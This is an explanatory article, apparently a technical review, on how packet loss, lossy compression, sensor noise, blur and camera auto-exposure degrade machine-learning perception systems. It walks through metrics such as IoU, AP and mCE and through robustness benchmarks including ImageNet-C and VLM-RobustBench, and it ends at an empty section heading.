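# How degraded data and limited computing power cause machine-learning perception systems to fail

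## How a deployed perception system gets its data

A perception system is software that turns sensor data such as images, video or laser scans into statements about the world, for example "stop sign ahead". It relies on a model, which is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted, example by example, until the outputs matched the known answers. Cities use perception systems to measure traffic, hospitals use them to look for anomalies in X-ray images, and vehicles use them to find the road and the objects on it. Developers commonly test a model on a stored collection of clean images, but a deployed model has to work with whatever the camera and network deliver, which may be noisy, compressed, incomplete or late.

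Operators often send camera images to a server that runs the model, because a strong model needs more computing power than is usually available on a lamp post. *ASTRA* (Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test network in New York City, where traffic cameras at busy Manhattan intersections stream live video to servers that estimate the density of pedestrians and vehicles.

A small perception system might have a single camera, mounted on a pole at a road junction and filming a stop sign. The camera sends its images over a mobile network to a distant server, where a model checks them for the sign. An application then sends the result to vehicles approaching the junction.

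### From the lens to the decision

Capture begins when light falls on the camera's sensor. A chip called the image signal processor turns the raw readings into an ordinary picture by working out colours and setting the brightness. In the dark, the readings become noisy, a long exposure blurs anything that moves, and automatic brightness control may overexpose a sign that reflects headlights. Capture also takes time. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) measured the delay by pointing a camera at a monitor, changing the monitor's colour and timing how long the change took to appear in the system's output. The camera was the main source of delay, which a faster camera would fix.

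Compression comes next, because raw video is too big to send. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used cameras of 1920 by 1200 pixels, mounted on light poles at the University of Waterloo. At three bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second, one such camera would produce about 1.7 gigabits every second. A codec compresses the video for sending and reconstructs it on arrival. *Lost in Transmission* (Chang and Fu, 2022) explains how the popular codec H.264 compresses video. It stores a few frames whole, called keyframes, and for the frames in between it stores only the differences from earlier ones. It then discards fine detail by rounding, a step called coefficient quantization, and packs the remaining numbers tightly. A lower bitrate (the number of bits per second of video) means coarser rounding, which may blur away the lettering on a distant sign.

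Stronger compression or lower resolution does not always reduce accuracy. *Optimizing video analytics inference pipelines* (2025) reports that going from 1080 to 720 lines in H.264 more than halved the decoding delay without losing accuracy. MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately, was the fastest to read but left faint flaws in dark or partly hidden areas, which slightly affected detection.

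The sender then cuts the compressed data into packets, the small units that a network carries. In *KISS*, Chuprov, Reznik and Zatsarenko (2025) built a laboratory network that sent road videos in packets of 1,400 bytes. The usual limit is 1,500 bytes, and a network splits larger packets into fragments. Sixteen of the 1,400 bytes identified the packet's source, its video, its number and the total number of packets. Without such numbering, a receiver cannot restore the order or detect a gap. The remaining 1,384 bytes held content, so a stop-sign image of 100,000 bytes would fill 73 packets.

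Some packets are lost on the way because a crowded link drops them, a weak radio signal garbles them, or the receiver's buffer, the memory where packets wait, overflows. The packet loss rate is the share of packets that never arrive. Even a low loss rate can leave many images incomplete. If a network loses one packet in a hundred at random, all 73 packets of the stop-sign image arrive only 48% of the time.

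The transmission protocol determines what happens when a packet is lost. Under TCP, the sender retransmits the packet, so the image arrives complete but late. UDP, which is common for live video, does not retransmit lost packets, so the image arrives on time with part of it missing. On mobile networks, most versions of TCP also slow down after any loss, as if the network were congested, even when a poor radio link caused the loss. *Congestion or No Congestion* (2024) addresses this problem.

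The decoder rebuilds the frames from the packets that arrived and tries to hide the gaps. If part of a keyframe is missing, the following frames add their differences to a damaged picture, and the damage follows the motion in the video until the next keyframe. In the stop-sign example, one lost packet could smear the sign for a second or more. Chang and Fu looked through 400 randomly chosen clips from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of test videos, and found damage that looked like this.

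The model now searches the reconstructed frame. It may fail because its training images contained no such damage, or because the processor running it is overloaded. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that an ordinary detection model processing one video stream at 30 frames per second can take up most of the capacity of a graphics processor at the network's edge. With more cameras, frames queue unless the operator lowers the resolution or frame rate or installs a smaller model.

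Some operators don't send images. Ning and colleagues put a small computer on each of their 14 poles and transmit only the detections. This reduces network traffic, but the model has to be small enough to run on the pole's computer, and a server that receives only detections has less information about a half-hidden object than one that receives the raw data.

Finally, an application decides how to use the model's result. It normally has a deadline, after which the result is no longer useful. In *MoS* (2026), a study of video analysis on a remote server, the limit was 800 milliseconds in total for computing at the camera's end, streaming and running the model. The deadline also affects the start of the chain, since a sender with little time and a slow connection has to compress the data more.

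Errors at this last stage are hard to see. Ordinary software tends to crash or show an error message, whereas the textbook chapter *Robust AI* describes machine-learning systems as often failing silently. If damage hides the stop sign, the server reports no stop sign, just as it would at a junction without one.

### Data quality, robustness and two kinds of cause

Data quality is how completely, accurately and promptly the data reaching a model represent what the sensor was pointed at. A lost packet makes the data less complete, coarse rounding makes them less accurate, and a queue makes them late. The model usually receives no indication of these faults. Reznik and Khokhlov (2021), in *From Extensive Data Collection to Intensive Quality Knowledge Production*, complained that large collections of internet measurements commonly come without a description of their quality, or with one that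 users ignore. The server in the example has the same problem if it receives pixels with no indication that the decoder estimated some of them.

In *Are Industrial ML Image Classifiers Robust to Data Affected by Network QoS Degradation?*, Zatsarenko, Marathe and colleagues (2023) define robustness as a model's ability to maintain a certain level of performance while the quality of its input data varies. In an experiment that closely resembles the stop-sign example, they sent images of stop signs and other traffic signs over a real wireless network under varying packet loss, then gave the received images to Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image recognition service.

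The definition doesn't specify how much variation a model must handle or how well it must perform. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) therefore ask developers to state the range of input changes and the loss of performance they will tolerate. Developers should tolerate much less loss in a model that helps doctors than in a spam filter. Calling the stop-sign model "robust" means little without these limits. Developers could instead test whether it loses less than five points of accuracy at packet loss rates up to 1%.

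Technological degradation is a loss of data quality caused by equipment, networks or limited resources, without any intent to mislead the model. Deliberate manipulation is a change to the input, or to the system that carries it, by someone who wants the model to fail. If an engineer sets a low bitrate to save money, the resulting loss of quality counts as technological degradation because the engineer did not intend to cause errors. Ben Braiek and Khomh make a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial changes, although their non-adversarial group is wider and includes snow on a traffic sign.

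A technical fault and an attack may do damage that looks the same. Zatsarenko and colleagues note that either can raise the packet loss rate. An attacker can flood the network with useless traffic without knowing anything about the model. Other attackers alter the image itself, for instance by searching for small changes that cause the model to make mistakes (adversarial examples).

### How a detector is scored

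The accuracy of a model that gives each image one label is the share of images it labels correctly. A detector must also draw a box around each object. Evaluators compare its box with one drawn by a person, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box around the stop sign is 100 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection usually counts as correct if the label is right and the IoU reaches a threshold, typically 0.5, as *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) explains. This box passes, and it would still pass if it were a third of the sign's width too far right.

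The two remaining kinds of error are false alarms and missed signs. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Ghasemi and colleagues combine precision and recall in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, and call the result accuracy. For live video, they use the detector's own output at the highest resolution and frame rate in place of true boxes, which nobody has time to draw. A score of 100% then means only that the detector's output matched its output on the best input, including any errors.

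A detector gives each box a confidence score, from 0 to 100 in Rekognition, and the application can discard boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Precision and recall both depend on that threshold, while average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out the calculation. In a small example, a test set contains four stop signs and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

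| Boxes counted so far | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 75% |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where the precision at each level of recall is the highest achieved at that level or any higher one. Each of the four signs accounts for a quarter of the recall range. Precision is 100% for the first two, 75% for the third and zero for the missed sign, so the AP is about 69%. The mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes of object. If the same detector had an AP of 51% for traffic lights and detected no other class, its mAP would be 60%. Researchers write AP50 for an IoU threshold of 0.5 and AP@[0.5:0.95] for an average over several thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The average is lower for the same detector because it includes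 stricter thresholds, so the two scores are not comparable.

Average precision (AP) uses confidence scores only to rank the boxes. If poor image quality lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and AP could stay the same, but an application with a fixed confidence threshold would start to miss signs. Confidence is also not a reliable measure of accuracy. In tests by Zatsarenko and colleagues, packet loss reduced confidence less than it reduced accuracy.

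A reported percentage drop in any of these scores can be either a difference in percentage points or a change relative to the starting value. Chang and Fu write that the worst of their simulated network links lowered the accuracy of action recognition, the task of naming what people in a video are doing, by up to 46.0%. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 23.4%, which is a drop of 46.0 percentage points, or 66% of the starting value. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that is also relative. It divides accuracy on degraded data by accuracy on clean data, which gives 0.34 in this example.

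Readers can't tell how low performance fell when a source reports a percentage drop without giving the starting value or saying whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Zatsarenko and colleagues, for example, report a "drop of 26%" for Rekognition in one setting. A starting accuracy of 70% would fall to 44% if they mean percentage points and to 52% if they mean a relative change.

### Source, network and model as one system

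Different groups usually handle the stages between the camera and the system's decision, and each tests its own stage by its own standard. A network engineer may accept 1% packet loss because web pages still load. Codec designers have long designed for human viewers, who overlook small flaws, and the model's developer has tested it on clean images. Every stage can pass its own test and the full system can still miss a stop sign.

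Sergei Chuprov and Leon Reznik, computer scientists who worked together at the Rochester Institute of Technology, have proposed treating the data source, the network and the model as a single system, which they call machine learning with integrated network. An early form of the idea appears in Chuprov, Khokhlov and colleagues (2022), *Influence of Transfer Learning on Machine Learning Systems Robustness to Data Quality Degradation*, which identifies packet loss as a major reason why models trained on good images do badly on the images they receive. The motive, stated most directly in *KISS*, is that existing tools for detecting attacks monitor the sensors, the network or the model, but not all three, so a network monitor can report lost packets but not how the loss affected the model's output. Chuprov and Reznik make the model's final performance the main measure and trace any drop in it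 back through the system. *mLINK* (2025), a later book chapter on the same idea, adds feedback, so that poor results can prompt a change in how the system collects data or trains the model.

Work from outside the group supports the complaint about separate testing. Ghasemi and colleagues found that most earlier studies of how to adjust video streams to changing conditions used recorded videos instead of a complete system running in real time. Such studies miss delays that arise only when the parts work together, for example when the system switches resolution.

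Results from the integrated view do not transfer well to other settings. Chuprov and colleagues' method requires measurements of how each kind of disturbance affects the model in a particular application, and they set their alarm thresholds from the 34 videos in their own experiment. In the group's earlier studies, some models for road images could tolerate packet loss of around 10%, while those for medical images could reliably tolerate only loss below 1%. An operator who wants to know how much loss the camera at the junction can tolerate would have to measure it with that camera, codec and model.

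## Noise, blur and automatic camera adjustments

A camera can degrade an image before any codec or network processes it. A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually between 0 (dark) and 255 (bright). These numbers are the model's only information about the scene, and noise, blur and exposure change them in different ways.

### How a camera alters pixel values

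Noise is random error in the pixel values. Some of it comes from light itself, which arrives as separate particles (photons), so the number that lands on a pixel varies by chance. This variation, called shot noise, is typically the square root of the number. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight varies by about 1%, and one that collects 100 at night by about 10%. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, name high temperature as another cause of noise. Researchers usually imitate sensor noise by adding to each pixel a random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, whose standard deviation sets the strength of the noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, imitates sparse but severe faults.

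Blur mixes the values of neighbouring pixels. An out-of-focus lens, for example, spreads each point of the scene over a small disc. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the edge of a stop sign and has the values 40, 40, 40, 200, 200 and 200. If blur replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the row becomes 40, 40, 93, 147, 200 and 200. The single step of 160 becomes three steps of about 53. The same blur would leave a bright letter stroke one pixel wide with only a third of its contrast.

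Motion blur is the same kind of averaging along the direction of movement, and its length is speed multiplied by exposure time. A car crossing the picture at 240 pixels per second is smeared over 60 pixels in a quarter-second exposure and over two pixels in a 1/120-second exposure.

In low light, the camera can avoid a long exposure by raising the gain, the amplification of the sensor's signal, but this also amplifies the noise. Too much exposure or gain permanently loses information. For example, once the red and white parts of a sign have both reached 255, the maximum pixel value, no later processing can recover the lettering.

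### The first measurements

*Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (Dodge and Karam, 2016) was the first large study of how such faults affect image classifiers. Dodge and Karam took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and made copies with increasing levels of blur, noise, contrast reduction, JPEG compression or JPEG2000 compression. They tested the copies on four networks of the time (Caffe Reference, VGG-CNN-S, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet), which their developers had trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

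Blur and noise reduced accuracy most in all four networks, and even moderate blur reduced it considerably. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the objects. One network correctly labelled a photograph of a Persian cat, but called it a toy poodle after slight blurring and a chow-chow after noise was added. Lower contrast and all but the strongest compression did much less harm.

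VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly under noise than the two shallower networks, and Dodge and Karam suggested that their depth might be the reason. Later results don't fit that explanation well. In *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018), Roy, Ghosh and colleagues compared six networks on two small image sets and found that the VGG networks withstood added noise better than the other conventional designs, including the much deeper ResNet50. They also built a network that reached 99.83% accuracy on clean photographs, well above the simpler network it was based on, but it was more sensitive to distortion than that network in almost every test.

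The effect of noise and blur also depends on what the images show. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, moderate noise and motion blur hardly affected recognition of handwritten digits, where the edges of the strokes carry most of the information. Defocus did more harm because it widened the strokes. On small colour photographs, all three distortions raised the error rate considerably.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

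Each of these studies chose its own types and strengths of distortion, so their results are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a common test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the set. Three of the types are noise and four are blur (defocus, motion, zoom and frosted glass). The other eight imitate weather, lighting or digital processing, such as fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. The test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, so developers should not use them in training.

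Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network from 2012. For each type of corruption c, the corruption error (CE) is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + E(3,c) + E(4,c) + E(5,c)] ÷ [A(1,c) + A(2,c) + A(3,c) + A(4,c) + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

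The table shows four of the 15 types for ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. ResNet-50's approximate errors are the published AlexNet errors multiplied by the published corruption errors.

| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, average error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% | 80% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 61.5% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61.3% | 78% |
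| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57% |

The average of these four is 72.5%. Over all 15 types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images only because it made fewer mistakes in general. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative score, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, as a percentage of those it adds for AlexNet. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error rate by 47.0 points (from 23.9% to 70.9%) and AlexNet's by 45.1 points (from 43.5% to 88.6%), which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104%. Its average over all corruption types is 105%. Some larger networks of the time did improve on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for instance, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%.

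Scores have fallen a long way since then. The best to date appears to be the 19.6 that *DINOv3* (2025) reports for an image encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on unlabeled images. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) that a simple classifier can use. In the same comparison, DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, scored 24.1, and two encoders trained on captioned images, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0.

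Papers do not always report scores on the same scale. *ODF-Net* (2026), for example, uses the name mCE for a plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. Without that division, ResNet-50 would score about 61 instead of 76.7. The score of 19.6 is less than a third of ResNet-50's on either scale.

A strong encoder does not guarantee a robust system. *MoPET* (2026) tested several ways of adapting encoders to medical images and then corrupted the test images. With DINOv3 as the encoder, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points when the whole network was retrained for the task, but by 29.9 points with a method that saves computation by training only a few added parts. The choice among the tested encoders made little difference.

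Noise is still a problem for CLIP, a widely used encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with captions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three CLIP-based classifiers under ten types of corruption. Gaussian noise at its strongest was the most harmful, reducing accuracy on ImageNet from 70–75% to 5–9%. In *SwordBench* (2026), CLIP's performance began to decline visibly at the third of five severity levels for Gaussian noise and at the fourth for shot noise. Of the 19 corruptions tested, only these two had a consistent effect across encoders.

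Noise can also affect similar models very differently on the same task. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared three models of the same general type, CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN. When the models had to recognise people, even minimal noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to the level of random guessing, while CLIP and SigLIP were much less affected.

### Why a network trained on clean images fails

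The best-tested explanation for errors on damaged images is that these images differ from the ones the network was trained on. Training does not control how a network responds to patterns that never occurred in its training images. If this mismatch causes errors, training on damaged images should prevent some of those errors, even though it does not improve the images.

Zhou and colleagues found that a mixture of motion blur, defocus and noise raised AlexNet's error rate from 42.9% to 53.1%. After they retrained only the first three layers on 50,000 distorted images, the error rate on distorted test images fell to 47.7%, while the rate on clean images did not change. Retraining removed 5.4 of the 10.2 points that the distortion had added, so about half of the increase came from the mismatch between clean training images and distorted test images, rather than from information missing in the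 images. The other half may be due to lost detail or to the limits of retraining only three layers.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur still failed on others.

Blur may also remove fine texture, such as fur, that a network uses to tell classes apart. Dodge and Karam offered this only as a possible explanation, but Zhou and colleagues later measured part of the effect in a small network for colour photographs. They calculated how much the strength of edges varied in the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that show where in the image a layer has found a certain pattern. Blur reduced this variation in the last pattern-detecting layer, which suggests that edge and texture information had been lost by that point. Retraining on blurred images brought the variation back close to its normal level. These measurements do not show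 how many errors the loss of information causes.

An experiment that reduced a network's reliance on texture gives stronger evidence. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had proposed repainting training photographs in the style of other pictures, so that texture no longer indicates the class. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted photographs. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 69.3%, compared with 76.7% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs. Less reliance on texture probably explains some of the improvement, but the repainted images also made the training data more varied.

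In another test that supports this, they ran a noise-removal filter over the images first, and the mCE rose to 82.1%. They attribute the rise to the filter also stripping subtle detail from images that had little or no noise.

Some networks depend more on fine detail than others. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which encoder design strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

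Dodge and Karam also looked for an explanation inside the network by comparing the outputs of VGG-16's layers for the photograph of the cat. Blur changed the first layer's output only slightly, but the difference had become large by the last of the pattern-searching layers. Noise disturbed the output from the first layer onward. They showed this for a single image.

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) measured the distance between the average CLIP embeddings of different image classes and the spread of embeddings within each class. Both shrank as corruption became more severe, so the embeddings of different classes crowded together. Across 76 test conditions (15 corruptions at five levels, plus clean images), the distance between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

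They explain the crowding with a simplified model that has only two classes. CLIP scales every embedding to the same length, so whatever a corruption adds leaves less room for everything else. In the model, the spread between the classes is

m ÷ (m + b + s² × (d + n))

where m is the strength of the features that distinguish the classes, b that of irrelevant features such as the background, d the systematic trace of the corruption, n its random part and s its severity. With m = 4, b = 4, d = 6 and n = 2, the spread is 0.50 on clean images, 0.25 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 2. The features that identify a stop sign are as strong as before, but they make up a smaller share of the embedding.

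To test whether crowding causes the errors or is only correlated with them, Bao and colleagues also adjusted a small part of CLIP while it was running to push the classes apart again. Accuracy rose on several sets of corrupted images. This supports their explanation, although the adjustment may also have helped in other ways.

Some encoders' outputs change little when images are degraded. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's features for 100 ImageNet images before and after blurring them or lowering their resolution, and found that the features stayed similar even when the images looked much worse.

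Zhang and colleagues found that a moderate shift in an image's embedding can change a classifier's answer. Their classifiers convert CLIP's embedding into scores for thousands of named or visual concepts, then choose a class from those scores. At the highest severity, the embeddings of damaged and clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The top-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images, and average accuracy fell to between 27% and 35%. In one example, losing random pixels changed the result from sulphur-crested cockatoo to American egret, another white bird.

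Some concepts moved much more than others. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the least stable ones and retrained the last step, accuracy on moderately damaged images rose by 0.7–1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8–9.5 points on a set of bird photographs. Discarding the same number at random never helped. The unstable concepts therefore caused some of the errors, but only a small share of those on ImageNet.

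### VLM-RobustBench: damage to models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words. In principle, they could compensate for a poor image by reasoning about what it is likely to show. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) tested how well this works for 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main results cover nine of these models, and the other two, which reason at length before answering, appear in a separate comparison.

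The test uses 49 ways of altering an image, for a total of 133 settings. Forty-two come in low, medium and high severity, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, are either on or off. The questions are multiple-choice and come from two existing sets. MMBench mainly tests whether a model can recognize what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions that need more reasoning. To limit the cost, the test uses a fifth of each set, which is 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

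They also asked the models every question without its image, which lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Damaging the images could therefore do much less harm on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B even did slightly better there on average with damaged images than with clean ones, because it made so little use of the images.

Strong upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, was the most harmful of the 133 settings on MMBench for all nine models, lowering their scores by between 26.3 and 33.9 points. Elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, was the next most harmful, followed by zoom blur, which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The table gives the average loss on MMBench in percentage points for two of the families.

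| Change to the image | Qwen3-VL: low | medium | high | InternVL3.5: low | medium | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models handle meaning well but are fragile to spatial changes. On MMBench, 65.5% of the cases in which a model lost more than ten points involved resampling or a change of geometry. The researchers suspect this is because most image encoders cut the picture into small square patches. Warping or resampling disturbs the pattern inside each patch, whereas a change of brightness leaves it in place. They did not test this explanation. By comparison, strong JPEG compression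 lowered the score of each family in the table by less than one point.

Strong shot noise lowered the scores of the Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families by more than 12 points, but those of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by only between five and six. Model size did not explain how often severe failures occurred, since the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models had the same low rate.

The paper claims that how severe a corruption looks is a weak predictor of how much harm it does. Its main example is glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass. At low severity, glass blur lowered the nine models' scores by 8.1 points on average, more than most other corruptions did at high severity, and it did less harm as the severity rose. This may be a result of how the test defines the levels. Glass blur normally moves neighbouring pixels around at random and also smooths the image, but the three levels in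 this test differ only in the amount of smoothing. The higher levels may do less harm because the extra smoothing hides the displaced pixels.

Within a single type of corruption, severity predicted the loss of accuracy on MMBench fairly well. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.71, where 1 would mean that every step up in severity lowered accuracy further. Accuracy fell by more than ten points in two of 378 cases at low severity, nine at medium and 38 at high.

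On MMMU-Pro the correlation was only 0.34, and in 56% of cases the harm did not rise steadily with severity. However, many of the losses were small, and one percentage point corresponds to only about five questions, so chance may explain some of this irregularity. Severity is a poor guide to harm mainly when comparing different types of damage, so an operator can't tell by looking at two damaged images which one the model will handle better.

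### A camera watching a scene that does not move

All of these tests use damage that researchers added to stored images. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is the Video Analytics Accuracy Fluctuating*, looked for damage that a working camera produces by itself. They began with public videos of roads and crowds in which almost nothing moved. The number of cars and people was nearly constant, but the number the detectors found kept changing from frame to frame. Lightweight models such as YOLOv5 fluctuated more than heavier ones.

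To find the cause, they built a scene from model cars and people, lit it with a fluorescent lamp and filmed it with a network camera. Nothing in the scene moved, so a steady detector should have returned the same count for every frame. For each pair of consecutive frames, they divided the change in the number of correctly detected objects by the number of objects present. They then removed possible causes one at a time and noted the largest change that remained.

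| Conditions, with YOLOv5 as the detector | Largest change between two frames |
|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent lamp | 17.4% |
| No compression, fluorescent lamp | 13.0% |
| No compression, flicker-free lamp | 8.7% |

Fluorescent lamps flicker about 120 times a second, too fast for most people to notice, but camera frames can capture the lamp at different points in its cycle. Without compression or flicker, the count still changed by up to 8.7%. The maximum change was 13.1% and 4.4% with two other cameras under the same conditions, and ranged from 4.3% to 21.7% across three face detectors.

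These percentages represent small numbers of objects. In a scene with 23 objects, changes of four, three and two objects would be 17.4%, 13.0% and 8.7%, so each step in the table could be a difference of one object in the worst pair of frames. The researchers' significance tests showed that compression and flicker affected the average number of detections, but the tests did not cover whether the count became steadier.

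Paul and colleagues attribute the remaining fluctuation to the camera's automatic settings. A video camera keeps adjusting its exposure time and gain to produce footage that looks smooth to people. The user can usually set only an upper limit on these values and does not know which ones the camera chose for a given frame. The researchers call the camera an "unintentional adversary" because the resulting differences, though too small for a viewer to notice, can change what a detector finds.

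They tested the idea by changing the limit on exposure time. The count varied by up to 13.0% with a limit of a quarter of a second, and by up to 8.7% with a limit of 1/120 of a second, which leaves the camera fewer exposure times to choose from. They describe this as only a partial confirmation. The camera did not report its settings, so they could not check whether the count changed when the exposure did. Random sensor noise also makes consecutive frames differ, even at fixed settings, and they did not measure how much of the variation it caused. Filming the scene with exposure and gain locked would separate the two causes.

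Other work makes it plausible that such small differences matter. Hendrycks and Dietterich also built sequences of more than 30 frames in which each frame differs very slightly from the last. When the image was gradually rescaled, the network ResNet-18 gave different answers for 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

An unsteady count causes problems for any software that tracks objects over time. The tracker that Paul and colleagues used gives each object a number and drops that number when the detector misses the object in a frame. If the object reappears, it gets a new number, so the tracker can record one parked car as several.

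As a remedy, they retrained YOLOv5 on 34,000 consecutive frames from real surveillance videos of different places, times of day and weather. They changed only the final part of the network, which took less than an hour and a half on one graphics card. On a public road video, the largest change between two frames fell from 42.1% to 32.5%. The tracker gave out 94 numbers with the retrained model, down from 157 with the original, which the researchers report as about 40% fewer tracking mistakes.

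The paper's manual count found 29 separate tracks in the video. The surplus of track numbers therefore fell from 128 to 65, but the tracker still assigned more than three times as many numbers as it should have. The tracking result comes from a single video, and the training frames are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

It is also unclear why the retraining helped. The original model had learned from a general collection of photographs. The new frames came from surveillance cameras at places such as road junctions and showed the same kinds of objects as the test video, so the retrained model may just have become better at finding cars and people from that kind of viewpoint. Comparing it with a model trained on single, unrelated images from the same cameras would have shown how much of the gain came from learning to cope with the camera's adjustments.

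## Lossy compression

Lossy compression makes an image or video file smaller by permanently discarding some of its data. Operators decide how strongly to compress, whereas noise and blur depend largely on the camera and the light. To save bandwidth without causing errors, operators need to know how much detail the model can do without.

### How a codec discards detail

JPEG, a very common format for photographs, divides an image into squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Gandor and Nalepa (2022), in *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, set out what happens next. The encoder describes each square as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is its coefficient, which the encoder calculates with a formula called the discrete cosine transform:

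F(u,v) = ¼ × C(u) × C(v) × Σ f(x,y) × cos((2x + 1)uπ ÷ 16) × cos((2y + 1)vπ ÷ 16)

Here f(x,y) is the value of the pixel in column x and row y, and the sum runs over all 64 pixels. The variables u and v, from 0 to 7, are the numbers of half-waves across and down the square. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for any other number. If every pixel has the value 100, F(0,0) is 800 and the other 63 coefficients are zero. Representing a letter or a sharp edge takes many of the finer patterns as well.

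The decoder could reverse this calculation and recover the square almost exactly. The next stage, coefficient quantization, causes the loss. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. The decoder multiplies the stored number by the same step size.

| Coefficient | Step size | After division | Stored | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
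| 37 | 10 | 3.7 | 4 | 40 |
| 18 | 10 | 1.8 | 2 | 20 |
| 37 | 50 | 0.74 | 1 | 50 |
| 18 | 50 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

A coefficient smaller than half the step size becomes zero, and its pattern disappears from the square. Zeros take up little space, so larger steps make smaller files. JPEG's quality setting, from 1 to 100, controls the step sizes. In Gandor and Nalepa's tests, every step was 1 at quality 100 and 255 at quality 1.

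H.264 compresses video in a similar way, but it first predicts each block from earlier frames or neighbouring parts of the same frame, then transforms and rounds only the difference between the prediction and the real picture. The quantization parameter (QP), from 0 to 51, sets the size of the rounding steps, which doubles with every six points. Going from QP 27 to 47 makes the steps about ten times larger. In examples from *CompSplat* (2026), this change removed fine detail, increased blur and made colours less accurate. Many operators instead set a constant rate factor (CRF), which lets the encoder vary the QP to keep perceived quality steady. As with QP, a higher CRF means stronger compression.

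### Fewer pixels or fewer frames

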